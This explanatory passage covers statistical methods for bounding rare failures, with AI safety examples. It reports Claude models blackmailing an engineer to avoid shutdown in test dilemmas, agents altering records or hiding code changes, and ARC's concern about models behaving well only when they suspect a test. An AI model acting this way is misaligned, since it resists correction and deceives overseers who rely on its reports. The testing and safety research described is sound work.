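Suppose System B also has a separate fault that makes it fail on some short requests, with a total probability of 0.00001. This brings its true failure probability to 0.00002. The tester doesn't know about this fault and still draws nearly all the cases from long requests. But the tester gives each draw a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming from ordinary traffic instead, so that every possible failure has some chance of being sampled.

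The 900 results will almost certainly look the same as before. The tester reports a failure probability of about 0.00001, half the true value, with a standard error of 10%. With 90,000 draws, the standard error falls to 1%, but the estimate is still close to half the true value 99.9% of the time.

The estimate is still unbiased. The fault appears in about one of every 111,000 runs of 900 draws. That failure has a weight of about 1,000, so the estimate jumps to about 111%, which is impossible for a probability. These rare results raise the average over all runs to 0.00002, but almost every tester gets a lower estimate.

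Drawing half the cases from ordinary traffic would keep every weight at 2 or below, so one failure could no longer produce such an estimate. But the tester would then need about 600,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing the fault, twice as many as with ordinary tests alone. Importance sampling needs fewer tests for the kinds of failure that the tester already knows how to reach.

Testers can bound the rate of rare failures with fewer tests if they have outside knowledge about where failures occur. Suppose engineers have established that only long requests can fail, and that these make up 1 in 10,000 requests. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests on long requests without a failure show with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of long requests fail, or 3 in 10 million of all requests. Showing this with ordinary requests would take about 10 million tests without a failure. If the engineers have overlooked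 a fault that affects short requests, the bound on all requests is invalid.

### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Importance sampling suits language models because a model assigns an explicit probability to every possible next word. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses the method to estimate query risk.

To see how much a single answer can miss, the researchers first gave 313 harmful requests to five models, without any tricks to get round their safeguards. For each request, they generated one answer by choosing the most likely word at each step, then sampled 10,000 answers at random. A separate judge model scored each answer for harm from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

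| Model | Requests with a harmful reply: one likeliest-word answer | Requests with at least one in 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply, so a request with one harmful reply in 10,000 counts as much as a request with 5,000. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but less safe after 1,000.

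The researchers acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, and with this many samples even rare mistakes matter. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless replies, a request that never got a harmful reply would still have a 63% chance of at least one flag. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge wrongly flagged no more than about 1 in 50,000 of that model's replies, but the error rate could be higher for other models.

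Sampling 10,000 replies to every request meant generating more than 15 million replies across the five models. To reduce this number, the researchers made an altered copy of each model that gave harmful replies more often. They sampled replies from the copy and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. For example, 500 replies were enough to estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000.

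That saving is much smaller than in the example of the long requests, where 900 draws replaced 10 million. One reason is that a reply's weight is a product over all its words, so small differences between the models compound. If one model gives each word in a 100-word reply a probability 5% higher than the other does, their probabilities for the whole reply differ by a factor of about 130. When the researchers altered a model more, they got more harmful replies, but the weights also varied more. They therefore tried many settings on a tenth of the requests and chose the one they expected to give the least variable estimates.

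The estimates mostly agreed with the rates from 10,000 ordinary samples. But the researchers excluded from this comparison every request whose samples contained no harmful reply, which was 82% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so it covers the risks that are easiest to measure. The exclusion also slightly distorts the comparison near its lower limit. A request with a true risk of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of producing no harmful replies and being excluded. If it is included, its observed rate averages 1.6 in 10,000, so even a perfect estimate would look too low on average.

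For one request, the estimated risk was 1 in 200 billion for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B. No practical amount of ordinary sampling could check either figure. If a model can give harmful replies of a kind that its altered copy rarely produces, the estimate could be far too low, as it was for the fault on short requests.

Rewording a request often changed its risk by more than sampling error could plausibly explain. The 25 rewordings of each request, which the researchers also used for their forecasts, came from another model and were not meant to defeat any safeguards. One request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes.

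| Model | Estimated risk, original wording | Estimated risk, riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | About 1 in a million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About 1 in 8 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

The highest of 25 estimates is probably somewhat too high, because chance errors help determine which estimate is highest. But when the researchers sampled ordinary replies to the riskiest wordings, harmful replies did appear after fewer tries. A precise estimate of query risk for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when a user asks the same thing in other words.

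The method also requires access to the model's internal parameters to make the altered copy, and outside testers of commercial models often don't have that access.

### What a deliberate search proves

Developers also use red teams, which are people or programs that try to make a system fail. If a red team finds an input with severity 0.9, the supremum is at least 0.9. This bound requires no confidence level and holds however the team found the input. The worst case under expected use is also at least 0.9 if the input has a positive probability in use. System A's forty-character string had zero probability in use until someone published it.

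A failure found this way is not evidence of how common failures are. A skilled team might find one of System B's failures in an afternoon by trying very long requests, and might just as quickly find a failure that no ordinary user would ever trigger.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose a program tries 10,000 prompts, each a small change to the one before. The rule of three doesn't apply, because the prompts are neither independent nor drawn from expected use, and all of them might be variations on one unpromising approach.

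The Alignment Research Center's 2024 proposal *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggests treating a red team as a random process that produces inputs. A tester can then ask how likely the process is to produce a failure, even if it hasn't produced one yet. If each attempt depends on earlier ones, each whole search counts as one independent sample. For example, if 59 teams search independently with the same methods and budget and none finds a failure, then with 95% confidence at most 5% of such searches would find one. The bound doesn't cover ordinary users, or attackers with other methods or more time.

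The tester needs the weights to turn the results of a search into a failure rate for expected use. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that any red-teaming method can become a form of importance sampling if the tester can compute these weights. The tester can do this for some programs because they choose each change to a prompt with known probabilities, but nobody can calculate the probability that a human red-teamer would write a particular prompt.

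### Estimating failures from a network's structure

Importance sampling and red-teaming both depend on finding inputs that cause failures. Wu and Hilton describe a case where the failure probability is easy to estimate even though no known method can find a failing input in a realistic amount of time. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits that looks random. Suppose a program fails only when this string equals one particular value. Since the outputs behave like random strings, the failure probability for a random input is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

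The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate failure probabilities for neural networks in a similar way, by reasoning from how a network computes its answer. The center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simplified example. Suppose an analysis of a network and of the program that checks its outputs shows that a catastrophe requires three conditions to hold at once. If the conditions are independent and each holds for one input in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Seeing one catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs, but about 3 million are enough to roughly estimate the probability of each condition.

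The result depends on the three conditions being independent. Suppose a hidden cause makes all three hold together for one input in a billion. The three separate probabilities barely change, and 3 million samples have a 99.7% chance of including no such input, but a catastrophe becomes a billion times as likely as estimated. The evidence for independence therefore has to come from the network's structure, because the samples can't provide it.

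The Center is particularly concerned about a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Such a model might make mistakes too rarely for any red team to see one. The Center hopes that analyzing the model's structure would reveal a higher probability of catastrophe than in a model that is actually safe. The estimate wouldn't have to be precise, because the Center expects deliberate catastrophes to be far more likely than accidental ones.

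### Experiments on small language models

Wu and Hilton tested the idea on small language models with one, two and four layers. They generated random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of English words or pieces of computer code. For each kind, they chose 256 tokens (words or parts of words) that a model rarely predicts as the next one, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They measured these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

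Two of the four methods used importance sampling, with altered distributions that favoured inputs likely to produce the chosen token. The other two worked from the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. The better of these, called Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits the final activations for each input into two parts that are uncorrelated across inputs. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 real inputs give about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the token. The estimate is accurate if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

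Both importance sampling methods beat QLD. The simpler activation method, which fits a normal distribution, did only slightly better than guessing the same probability for every token. In its proposal, the Center acknowledged that its approach had not yet beaten importance sampling.

The ranking depends partly on how the experimenters scored errors. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, Wu and Hilton's penalty is

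p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero would get an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* objects that a tester in practice wouldn't have any true probabilities to fit the formula to. Without the adjustment, the importance sampling methods often gave exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because they had found no input that produced them.

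That 2026 paper introduces a penalty that stays finite at zero and a new method based on multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose a program scores how close each set of activations comes to producing the token. It keeps the closest tenth, makes randomly varied copies that score at least as well as the lowest-scoring set it kept, and repeats the process. If it takes six rounds to reach the token, and a tenth pass each time, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

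When the penalty treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, QLD did better because its estimates tended to be too high. The best method therefore depends on how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm.

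Even the true probabilities are uncertain in this experiment. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured rate has a relative standard error of about 48%. The new method also generates activations from a fitted distribution, some of which may not correspond to any real text. The researchers therefore describe its estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certified bounds.

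### Beating sampling on random networks

The Center has had clearer success with simpler networks whose weights are random instead of trained. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate such a network's average output without running it on any inputs. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes summary statistics, such as the activations' means and correlations. This works well in wide networks, where each activation adds up many small contributions that are nearly independent.

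For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, their best methods had a squared error 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling did for the same amount of arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the error was about 1,000 times smaller, but with eight, the most detailed versions of the methods did worse than sampling.

In another experiment, they estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold. Their method used about as much arithmetic as running the network on 5,695 random inputs. Counting how many of that many samples exceed the threshold is less accurate than guessing zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. The new method's typical error stayed below 30% for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, and it remained more accurate than the other methods until the probability approached 1 in 57 million.

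None of this carries over directly to a trained network. Training selects the weights for what they do, so the layers can depend on each other in ways that random layers almost never would. The Center's 2024 proposal describes a network that computes the same complicated yes-or-no function in two successive layers and fails whenever the answers agree. Since the answers always agree, the network always fails. But a method that models one layer at a time can't detect this, so it treats the answers as independent coin flips and estimates a failure probability of 50%.

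In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center conjectures that every network has a short explanation of its structure that would let a method of this kind do at least as well as sampling. A tester would still have to find that explanation, so the Center hopes to build it up during training, as the structure forms. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Center admits that it doesn't yet fully understand any nontrivial example of this part of the plan. The methods also need a mathematical description of the inputs, and the researcher adds that the Center has spent very little time on real-world inputs, such as the requests people send to chatbots.

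## Choosing or training a system by its worst case

The rule of three applies to a system that the developer settled on before testing. Developers often use test results to decide which of several systems to release, and a system picked for its clean record may have been lucky. Suppose a developer wants a system that fails in at most 0.1% of uses and has 1,000 candidates, all of which fail in 0.2% of uses, independently of each other. Each has only a 0.25% chance of passing 2,995 tests, which would be enough tests for a single system. But the chance that at least one of the 1,000 candidates passes is about 92%.

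### More candidates, more tests

The union bound shows how many extra tests the developer needs. It states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. A candidate that fails in more than a share ε of uses passes n independent tests with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). With K candidates, the chance that any bad one passes is therefore at most K × e^(−εn). To keep this chance at or below δ, it is enough to have

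n ≥ ln(K/δ) / ε

| Candidates | Clean tests to show a failure probability of at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 5,300 |
| 1,000 | 9,900 |
| 1 million | 16,800 |
| 1 billion | 23,700 |

Alamo and colleagues point out that engineers can therefore consider very large families of designs with a reasonable number of samples. For example, a machine with ten dials of ten positions each has ten billion settings, but about 26,000 tests are enough to cover them all.

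The developer can run every candidate on the same tests, because the union bound doesn't require their failures to be independent. With 95% confidence, every candidate that has no failures in testing meets the target, so the developer can choose the cheapest or fastest of them. But K has to count every candidate the developer might have chosen, not only the ones that did well.

Combining the union bound with Hoeffding's inequality gives a similar result for averages. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample means of all K candidates are within

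t = √(ln(2K/δ) / (2n))

of their true means. For 1,000 tests at 95% confidence, the margin is 0.043 for one candidate and 0.073 for 1,000. If the developer picks the candidate with the lowest sample mean, its true mean is at most 2t above that of the best candidate.

Picking the candidate with the lowest sample maximum gives no such assurance about the worst case. Suppose 999 candidates are like System B and one is like System A. After 1,000 tests of each, about 990 candidates have a sample maximum of 0, so a developer who picks one of them at random has about a 1 in 990 chance of getting the system that never fails.

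### Families too large to count

If a setting can take any value in a range, K is infinite. But on a finite set of tests, many candidates produce the same pattern of passes and failures. Suppose each candidate fails above a certain temperature, which can be any number. On a thousand tests at different temperatures, the candidates can produce only 1,001 different patterns.

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how varied these patterns can be. *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) defines it as the largest number of test cases on which the family can produce every possible pattern. For the temperature family it is 1, because no candidate fails at the lower of two temperatures and passes at the higher one. If the VC dimension is v, the number of patterns on n tests grows no faster than about nᵛ, instead of 2ⁿ, so v × ln n roughly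 replaces ln K.

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, give a bound that covers averages and clean records together. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a candidate with observed failure rate L has a true failure rate of at most

L + √(Lv/n) + v/n

If L is 0, only the v/n term remains. If L is larger, the square-root term dominates, so bounding a low failure rate again takes fewer tests than bounding a high one.

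Large neural networks can often memorise their entire training set, whatever the labels are. Their VC dimension is then at least n, which makes the bound useless. Developers can instead test the finished network on cases they haven't used for training or for choosing between versions, and apply the bound for a single system.

### Designing against sampled conditions

Engineers often choose the numbers in a design instead of picking a design from a list. In the scenario approach, they draw N conditions at random and find the best design that meets the requirements in all of them. Suppose an engineer samples 59 floods and builds the lowest wall that would hold them all back. The wall is as high as the highest flood, so by the rule of 59, the engineer can be 95% confident that at most 5% of future floods would overtop it.

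Picallo and Dörfler (2019), in *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization*, give the general result for a design with d adjustable numbers. The probability that the design violates its requirements in more than a share ε of new conditions is at most

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to d − 1

This is B(N, ε, d − 1), the chance of at most d − 1 failures in N tests. Choosing d numbers therefore takes as many samples as testing a fixed system while allowing up to d − 1 failures.

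| Adjustable numbers | Samples for ε = 5% at 95% confidence | Highest possible average violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 93 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 311 | 3.2% |
| 100 | About 2,330 | 4.3% |

The result applies to convex problems, in which a blend of two designs that are acceptable in some condition is also acceptable in that condition. It also assumes there is always exactly one best design. In such problems, at most d of the sampled conditions determine the design, and the engineer could remove any of the others without changing it.

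This fact explains the last column of the table. Suppose the engineer draws one more condition after finishing the design. If the design violates the new condition, adding that condition to the sample would change the best design. The new condition must then be one of those that determine the best design for all N + 1 conditions, and there are at most d of those. Each of the N + 1 conditions is equally likely to have been drawn last, so the chance of a violation is at most d/(N + 1).

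As with a single system, higher confidence requires relatively few extra samples. With ten adjustable numbers, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises the number of samples needed from 311 to about 450. *From Global to Local* applies the scenario approach to safety checks that a program has learned, and the 2026 paper notes that a permitted error as small as 0.001 is usually practical for engineers.

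The engineer can also adjust the bound after seeing how many conditions determine the design. Picallo and Dörfler describe a formula for doing this. In a problem with ten adjustable numbers and 311 conditions, the 95% bound on the violation rate falls from 5% to about 2.2% if only one condition determines the design. If ten do, it rises to about 6.9%, because the bound now depends on the data. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026) describes extensions of this idea to nonconvex problems.

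A single extreme condition can make a design very expensive, so engineers sometimes discard a few of the sampled conditions. They then need a larger sample to keep the same guarantee, because the choice of which conditions to discard also depends on the data. With ten adjustable numbers, discarding one condition raises the required sample from 311 to about 420. Picallo and Dörfler use a method of this kind to take as much power as possible from wind and solar generators in an electricity network while keeping voltages within limits at least 95% of the time.

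As with a clean test record, the guarantee covers only how often a design violates its requirements, not by how much. The same is true if the engineer chooses the design whose highest loss across the N samples is smallest, and counts that loss as one more adjustable number.

### Why a repaired system needs new tests

Developers usually fix the failures that testing reveals. Suppose a system fails in 2% of uses, each time for a slightly different reason. A tester runs 1,000 tests and sees 20 failures, and a programmer patches only those 20 cases. The system now passes all 1,000 tests, but it still fails in almost 2% of uses. Applying the rule of three to these results would wrongly bound the failure rate at 0.3%. The patched system would have about a 1 in 600 million chance of passing 1,000 new tests.

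The programmer chose the patched system after seeing the results, so the union bound would have to cover every patch the programmer might have written. There are 256¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patches of 1,000 characters, if each character can take 256 values. Showing a failure probability of at most 0.1% for all of them would take about 5.5 million clean tests, compared with 3,000 new tests for the finished system alone.

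Butler and Finelli describe repeated testing and repair as producing a sequence of different programs, so each bug fix creates a new program that has not yet been tested.

Training can improve a model's test score without fixing the wider problem, as Anthropic found with its Claude models. The models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar situations. This reduced the rate of harmful actions across three such tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%.

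However, training on situations like the tests didn't reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that such training is risky, because it makes the problem harder to detect without solving much of it. Training on another dataset, in which people facing ethical dilemmas asked the model for advice, improved the test results equally with one twenty-eighth as much text, and it improved the audit results too. After improving results on the blackmail tests, Anthropic explored new simulated settings and found other failures, including AI agents that altered records or hid a code change.

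A developer can keep repairing a system and still get a valid guarantee by drawing new tests for every version. Alamo and colleagues call this sequential probabilistic validation:

1. Choose the highest acceptable failure probability ε and a permitted error δ for the whole process.
2. In round k, test the current version on ln(π²k²/(6δ))/ε new independent cases.
3. If it passes them all, accept it. Otherwise, repair it and begin the next round.

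A version that fails too often passes round k with probability at most 6δ/(π²k²). These bounds sum to δ over all rounds, so the developer doesn't have to decide in advance how many repairs to try. For ε = 0.1% and 95% confidence, the first round takes about 3,500 tests, the tenth about 8,100, and all ten together about 65,000. The developer can use failures from earlier rounds to guide repairs, but can't reuse those tests to validate the new version, because the new version depends on their results.

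Requiring a perfect record can cause a developer to reject good systems indefinitely. Suppose the best system anyone could build fails in 0.08% of uses, which meets the 0.1% target. Because each round has more tests than the last, the chance that any version ever passes is at most 14%, even with unlimited rounds, by a calculation that Alamo and colleagues use. They therefore allow more failures in later rounds and add tests to match. The permitted share of failures rises towards 0.1%, so a system that fails in 0.08% of uses will eventually pass.

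### Training on the worst example

Developers can also try to reduce the worst result during training. Usually, though, they train a neural network to minimise its average loss, where the loss measures how badly the network does on an example. At each step, the training program picks a few examples at random and calculates the gradient of their average loss, which is the direction in which changing the network's parameters would raise that loss fastest. It then moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction.

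Estimating the gradient from a random example works for the average loss because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the estimate is unbiased. But the gradient of the maximum loss depends only on the worst example. In a training set of 100,000 examples, a random draw has a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking that example, and the others may move the parameters in the opposite direction.

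Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler get round this with a game between two programs. One trains the network in the usual way, while the other chooses the examples to make the loss as high as possible. The second program picks half of the examples uniformly at random and the rest according to weights, raising an example's weight whenever the network does badly on it. They prove that if the training program makes a limited number of mistakes on any sequence of examples, a majority vote among a small number of versions of the network will, with high probability, classify every training example correctly.

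The method was tested on detecting faces in about 274,000 small images, a tenth of which were used as a test set. The network made no training errors after about 30 passes through the data, whereas with ordinary training it still got 0.13% of the training images wrong after 14,000 passes. At that error rate, the network gets only one training image in 769 wrong, so a random batch of 64 contains a mistake to learn from about once in 12 steps, while about half of every batch is useful with the new method.

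The new method got 0.14% of the test images wrong (about 38 mistakes), compared with 0.35% (about 96) for ordinary training. This improves average performance but doesn't bound the worst case on new images. The experiment also favoured the new method, because Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler had first removed every image that an ordinary trained network got wrong. They did this to ensure that an error-free network existed, but it probably also removed many mislabelled or unusual images.

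### Learning from a few rare cases

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler also explain why the last few training errors can matter. Suppose 0.1% of images are of a rare kind, such as a watermelon with markings that look like eyes. A network with an average error of 0.1% could get every one of these wrong. Correcting this often takes far fewer rare examples than learning about them from scratch would.

In a simplified version of their example, the network has already learned from typical images that a face might need eyes, a nose, a mouth and skin colour. This leaves 16 possible rules, each requiring a different subset of these features. The correct rule requires all four, and each of the other 15 gets at least an eighth of the rare images wrong. By the union bound, 43 rare images are enough to eliminate all 15 wrong rules with 95% confidence. Collecting that many would take about 43,000 training images.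 Without this knowledge, showing that a single rule gets at most 0.1% of rare images wrong would take 3,000 rare images, or about 3 million training images.

The saving depends on typical images ruling out all but a few rules, and on every wrong rule that remains failing often on rare images. The trained network also has to get all 43 rare examples right, because it could get every one of them wrong and still have a low average loss.

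The usual objection to minimising the maximum loss is that a single bad example can spoil the result. If someone has labelled a clear photograph of a face "not a face", a perfect face detector has the highest possible loss on that example. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler offer two standard remedies, one of which is to train on a random subset small enough to leave out all the bad examples but large enough to include some rare ones. They calculate that the chance of failure is at most 3% if there are at least about 4,600 rare examples for every bad one. With ten bad examples in a million, the subset would contain only 1,000 examples.

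The other remedy is to let the training program ignore a fixed number of examples and minimise the highest loss among the rest. This uses more of the data, but the program may ignore difficult, correctly labelled examples instead of bad ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler acknowledge that neither remedy can work if bad examples outnumber rare ones.

### Training on the worst group

A less extreme method divides the examples into groups and minimises the average loss of the worst group. A tester can estimate each group's average, so the union bound can give a guarantee for all the groups at once. With four groups and 1,000 new tests in each, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ±0.05 for all four averages at 95% confidence.

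Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues applied this method to neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where waterbirds usually appeared in front of water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird in front of land, so a network could do well on average by relying on the background. The other tasks were to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs and to judge whether one sentence contradicts another.

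| Accuracy on the worst group in the test set | Birds | Hair colour | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Worst-group training | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Average training, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Worst-group training, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Without early stopping, worst-group training made little difference on two of the three tasks. The networks had memorised nearly all the training examples, so the loss was close to zero in every group, and minimising the worst group's loss was almost the same as minimising the average. Early stopping prevents memorisation, so the network has to trade groups off against each other, and worst-group training then favours the weakest group. Worst-group training with early stopping lowered average accuracy across all groups by only about one to three percentage points compared with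 average training.

Small groups still had larger errors on new examples. In one network that classified birds, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points from training to test images in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant they tuned. Like Hoeffding's margin, this term is larger for smaller groups.

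### How much data several groups need

Researchers later studied how many examples a developer needs to do well on all of k groups at once. Suppose the set of candidates has VC dimension v and one candidate makes no mistakes on any group. If the developer decides in advance how many examples to collect from each group, the total needed is proportional to v × k. If the developer instead collects more from the groups where the system still does badly, the total falls to about v + k.

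Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, describe a procedure in which the developer trains a model on a mixture of all the groups and tests it on each one. If the model's average error across groups is at most ε, at most half the groups can have an error of 2ε or more. The developer sets aside the groups with an error below 2ε and repeats the process with a new model on the rest. With 100 groups, about seven rounds are enough.

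Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, show that even a few rounds help. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas give the following totals for 100 groups and a VC dimension of 1,000, each multiplied by 1/ε.

| Rounds of data collection | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 |
| 3 | About 10,000 |
| About 7 | 1,100 |

Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* that if no candidate is perfect, a total number of examples proportional to (v + k)/ε² is achievable and, up to logarithmic factors, as low as possible. Hanashiro and colleagues find that wrong labels also increase the number of examples needed to check each group. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, even a perfect model appears to have a 25% error rate. Telling 25% from 26% takes about 10,000 examples per group, or about a million for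 100 groups, for the same reason that high failure rates take more tests to measure than low ones. No method can avoid needing this many examples unless learning each group separately takes fewer.

Attias and colleagues study a related problem in which an adversary can replace each input with any of k known variants, such as different wordings of a request. The developer wants the loss on each input's worst variant to be low on average across inputs. Their bound on the number of examples covers only the known variants and is proportional to k × ln k, which is about 80 when k is 25.

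Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, trained language models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They grouped the problems by how often the model had recently found a correct answer in eight tries, and gave more weight to the groups with higher losses. The share of test problems that the models solved at least once in eight tries was 9% to 13% higher than with ordinary training. This measure counts only a model's best answer to each problem, so it doesn't show whether the worst answers improved.

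The standard method for worst-group training also needs a group label for every training and validation example, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that these labels can be hard to get and that groups shrink when several misleading features are involved. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 groups, so the 4,795 bird images would average fewer than five per group.

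Groups don't help with rare failures that are spread evenly among them. If System B's failures are equally common in every group, each group has a mean severity of 0.00001, and training that uses only group averages has almost nothing to correct.

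## Learning by trial when a single extreme outcome counts

Testing every candidate thousands of times can be impractical, so developers often decide after each result which candidate to try next. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. In each round, a learner picks one of several sources with unknown distributions and sees one outcome from that source only. The learner's regret is how far it falls short of someone who knew the distributions from the start.

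### When the total counts

Suppose each outcome is a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner wants the lowest total. Someone who knew the distributions would always use the source with the lowest mean, however many rounds there were. The learner therefore only has to find out which source that is, and a moderate number of trials is enough.

For example, suppose two sources have means that differ by 0.1. The learner tries each 1,000 times, then uses the one with the lower average for the rest of a million rounds. By Hoeffding's inequality, the two averages are in the wrong order with probability at most e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. The 1,000 trials of the worse source add about 100 to the total regret, and the risk of choosing wrongly adds less than 5 on average. The regret is therefore about 0.0001 per round.

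### When only the best result counts

A developer who tries many training settings usually keeps only the best model, so what matters is the lowest loss, not the total. (For a red team looking for the most severe failure, the highest value matters instead.) Nishihara and colleagues show with a small example how much this changes the learning problem. Source 1 always gives a loss of 1/2. Source 2 gives a loss of 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4. The learner has two trials.

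| Trials | Expected lowest cost |
|---|---|
| Both from source 1 | 1/2 |
| Both from source 2 | 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 |
| One from each | 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 |

A second trial of source 1 adds nothing, while a trial of source 2 has a chance of producing a 0 and can't make the result worse. Using both sources is therefore better than using either one alone. This can't happen when the total counts, because the expected total from a mixture always lies between the expected totals from using each source alone.

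The best single source also depends on the number of trials. With three trials, source 2 alone has an expected lowest cost of 27/64, or about 0.42, which is lower than source 1's. Source 1 still has the lower mean.

In another example from Nishihara and colleagues, the learner can choose among infinitely many sources, one for each number s between 0 and 1. Source s gives a loss of s with probability s, and a loss of 1 otherwise. After T trials of source s, the expected lowest loss is s + (1 − s)ᵀ⁺¹.

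| Trials | Best s | Expected lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| 1,000 | 0.0069 | 0.0079 |

With more trials, the learner can look for rarer and better results. But after only 100 trials, the source that is best for 1,000 has an expected lowest cost of 0.50, about nine times that of the source that is best for 100. A learner who doesn't know when the trials will end therefore can't tell which source is best, even if they know the distributions fully.

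### Why no strategy can promise to keep up

Nishihara and colleagues compare a learner with the best single source by counting trials. If the learner needs T′ trials to match the expected lowest cost that the best source reaches in T, the extreme regret is T′/T. A difference in costs would be too lenient, because with costs between 0 and 1, any learner that keeps trying every source eventually gets close to the lowest possible cost. A ratio of costs would be too harsh. Suppose the best source costs 0 half the time and 1 otherwise, and the learner wastes one trial on another source. The learner's expected lowest cost is then twice as high after every later trial, although one extra trial would close the gap.

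A learner who tries K sources in turn takes at most K times as long as the best one. Nishihara and colleagues prove that no strategy can promise anything better. For every strategy, there are K sources for which it takes about K times as long as the best single source, at larger and larger numbers of trials. The proof hides rare low costs where earlier results can't reveal them:

1. Let almost every outcome cost 1. Add a series of much lower costs α₁, α₂ and so on, each far smaller than the last, where a cost of αᵢ comes up with probability αᵢ. Assign each of these costs to one of the K sources by a separate random draw.
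2. In about ln(1/αᵢ)/αᵢ trials, the source with cost αᵢ produces it with probability at least 1 − αᵢ. Someone who knew the right source would therefore expect a lowest cost below 2αᵢ.
3. The learner has seen only higher costs so far, and these give almost no information about which source has αᵢ. Averaged over the K possibilities, each trial finds it with probability αᵢ/K, whichever source the learner picks, so the search takes about K times as long.
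4. For each low cost, the random draw is this unfavourable with probability at least 1/K. At least one complete assignment must therefore be this unfavourable infinitely often.

Suppose one of ten sources gives an excellent result once in a million trials. Someone who knows which source it is needs about 3 million trials for a 95% chance of seeing the result, while a learner who doesn't know needs about 30 million. Once the learner sees the result, they know which source gives it, but another source may give an even better and rarer one.

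Moving a cost of αᵢ from one source to another changes each source's mean by less than αᵢ, so a learner whose objective is the total cost can ignore the change for a long time.

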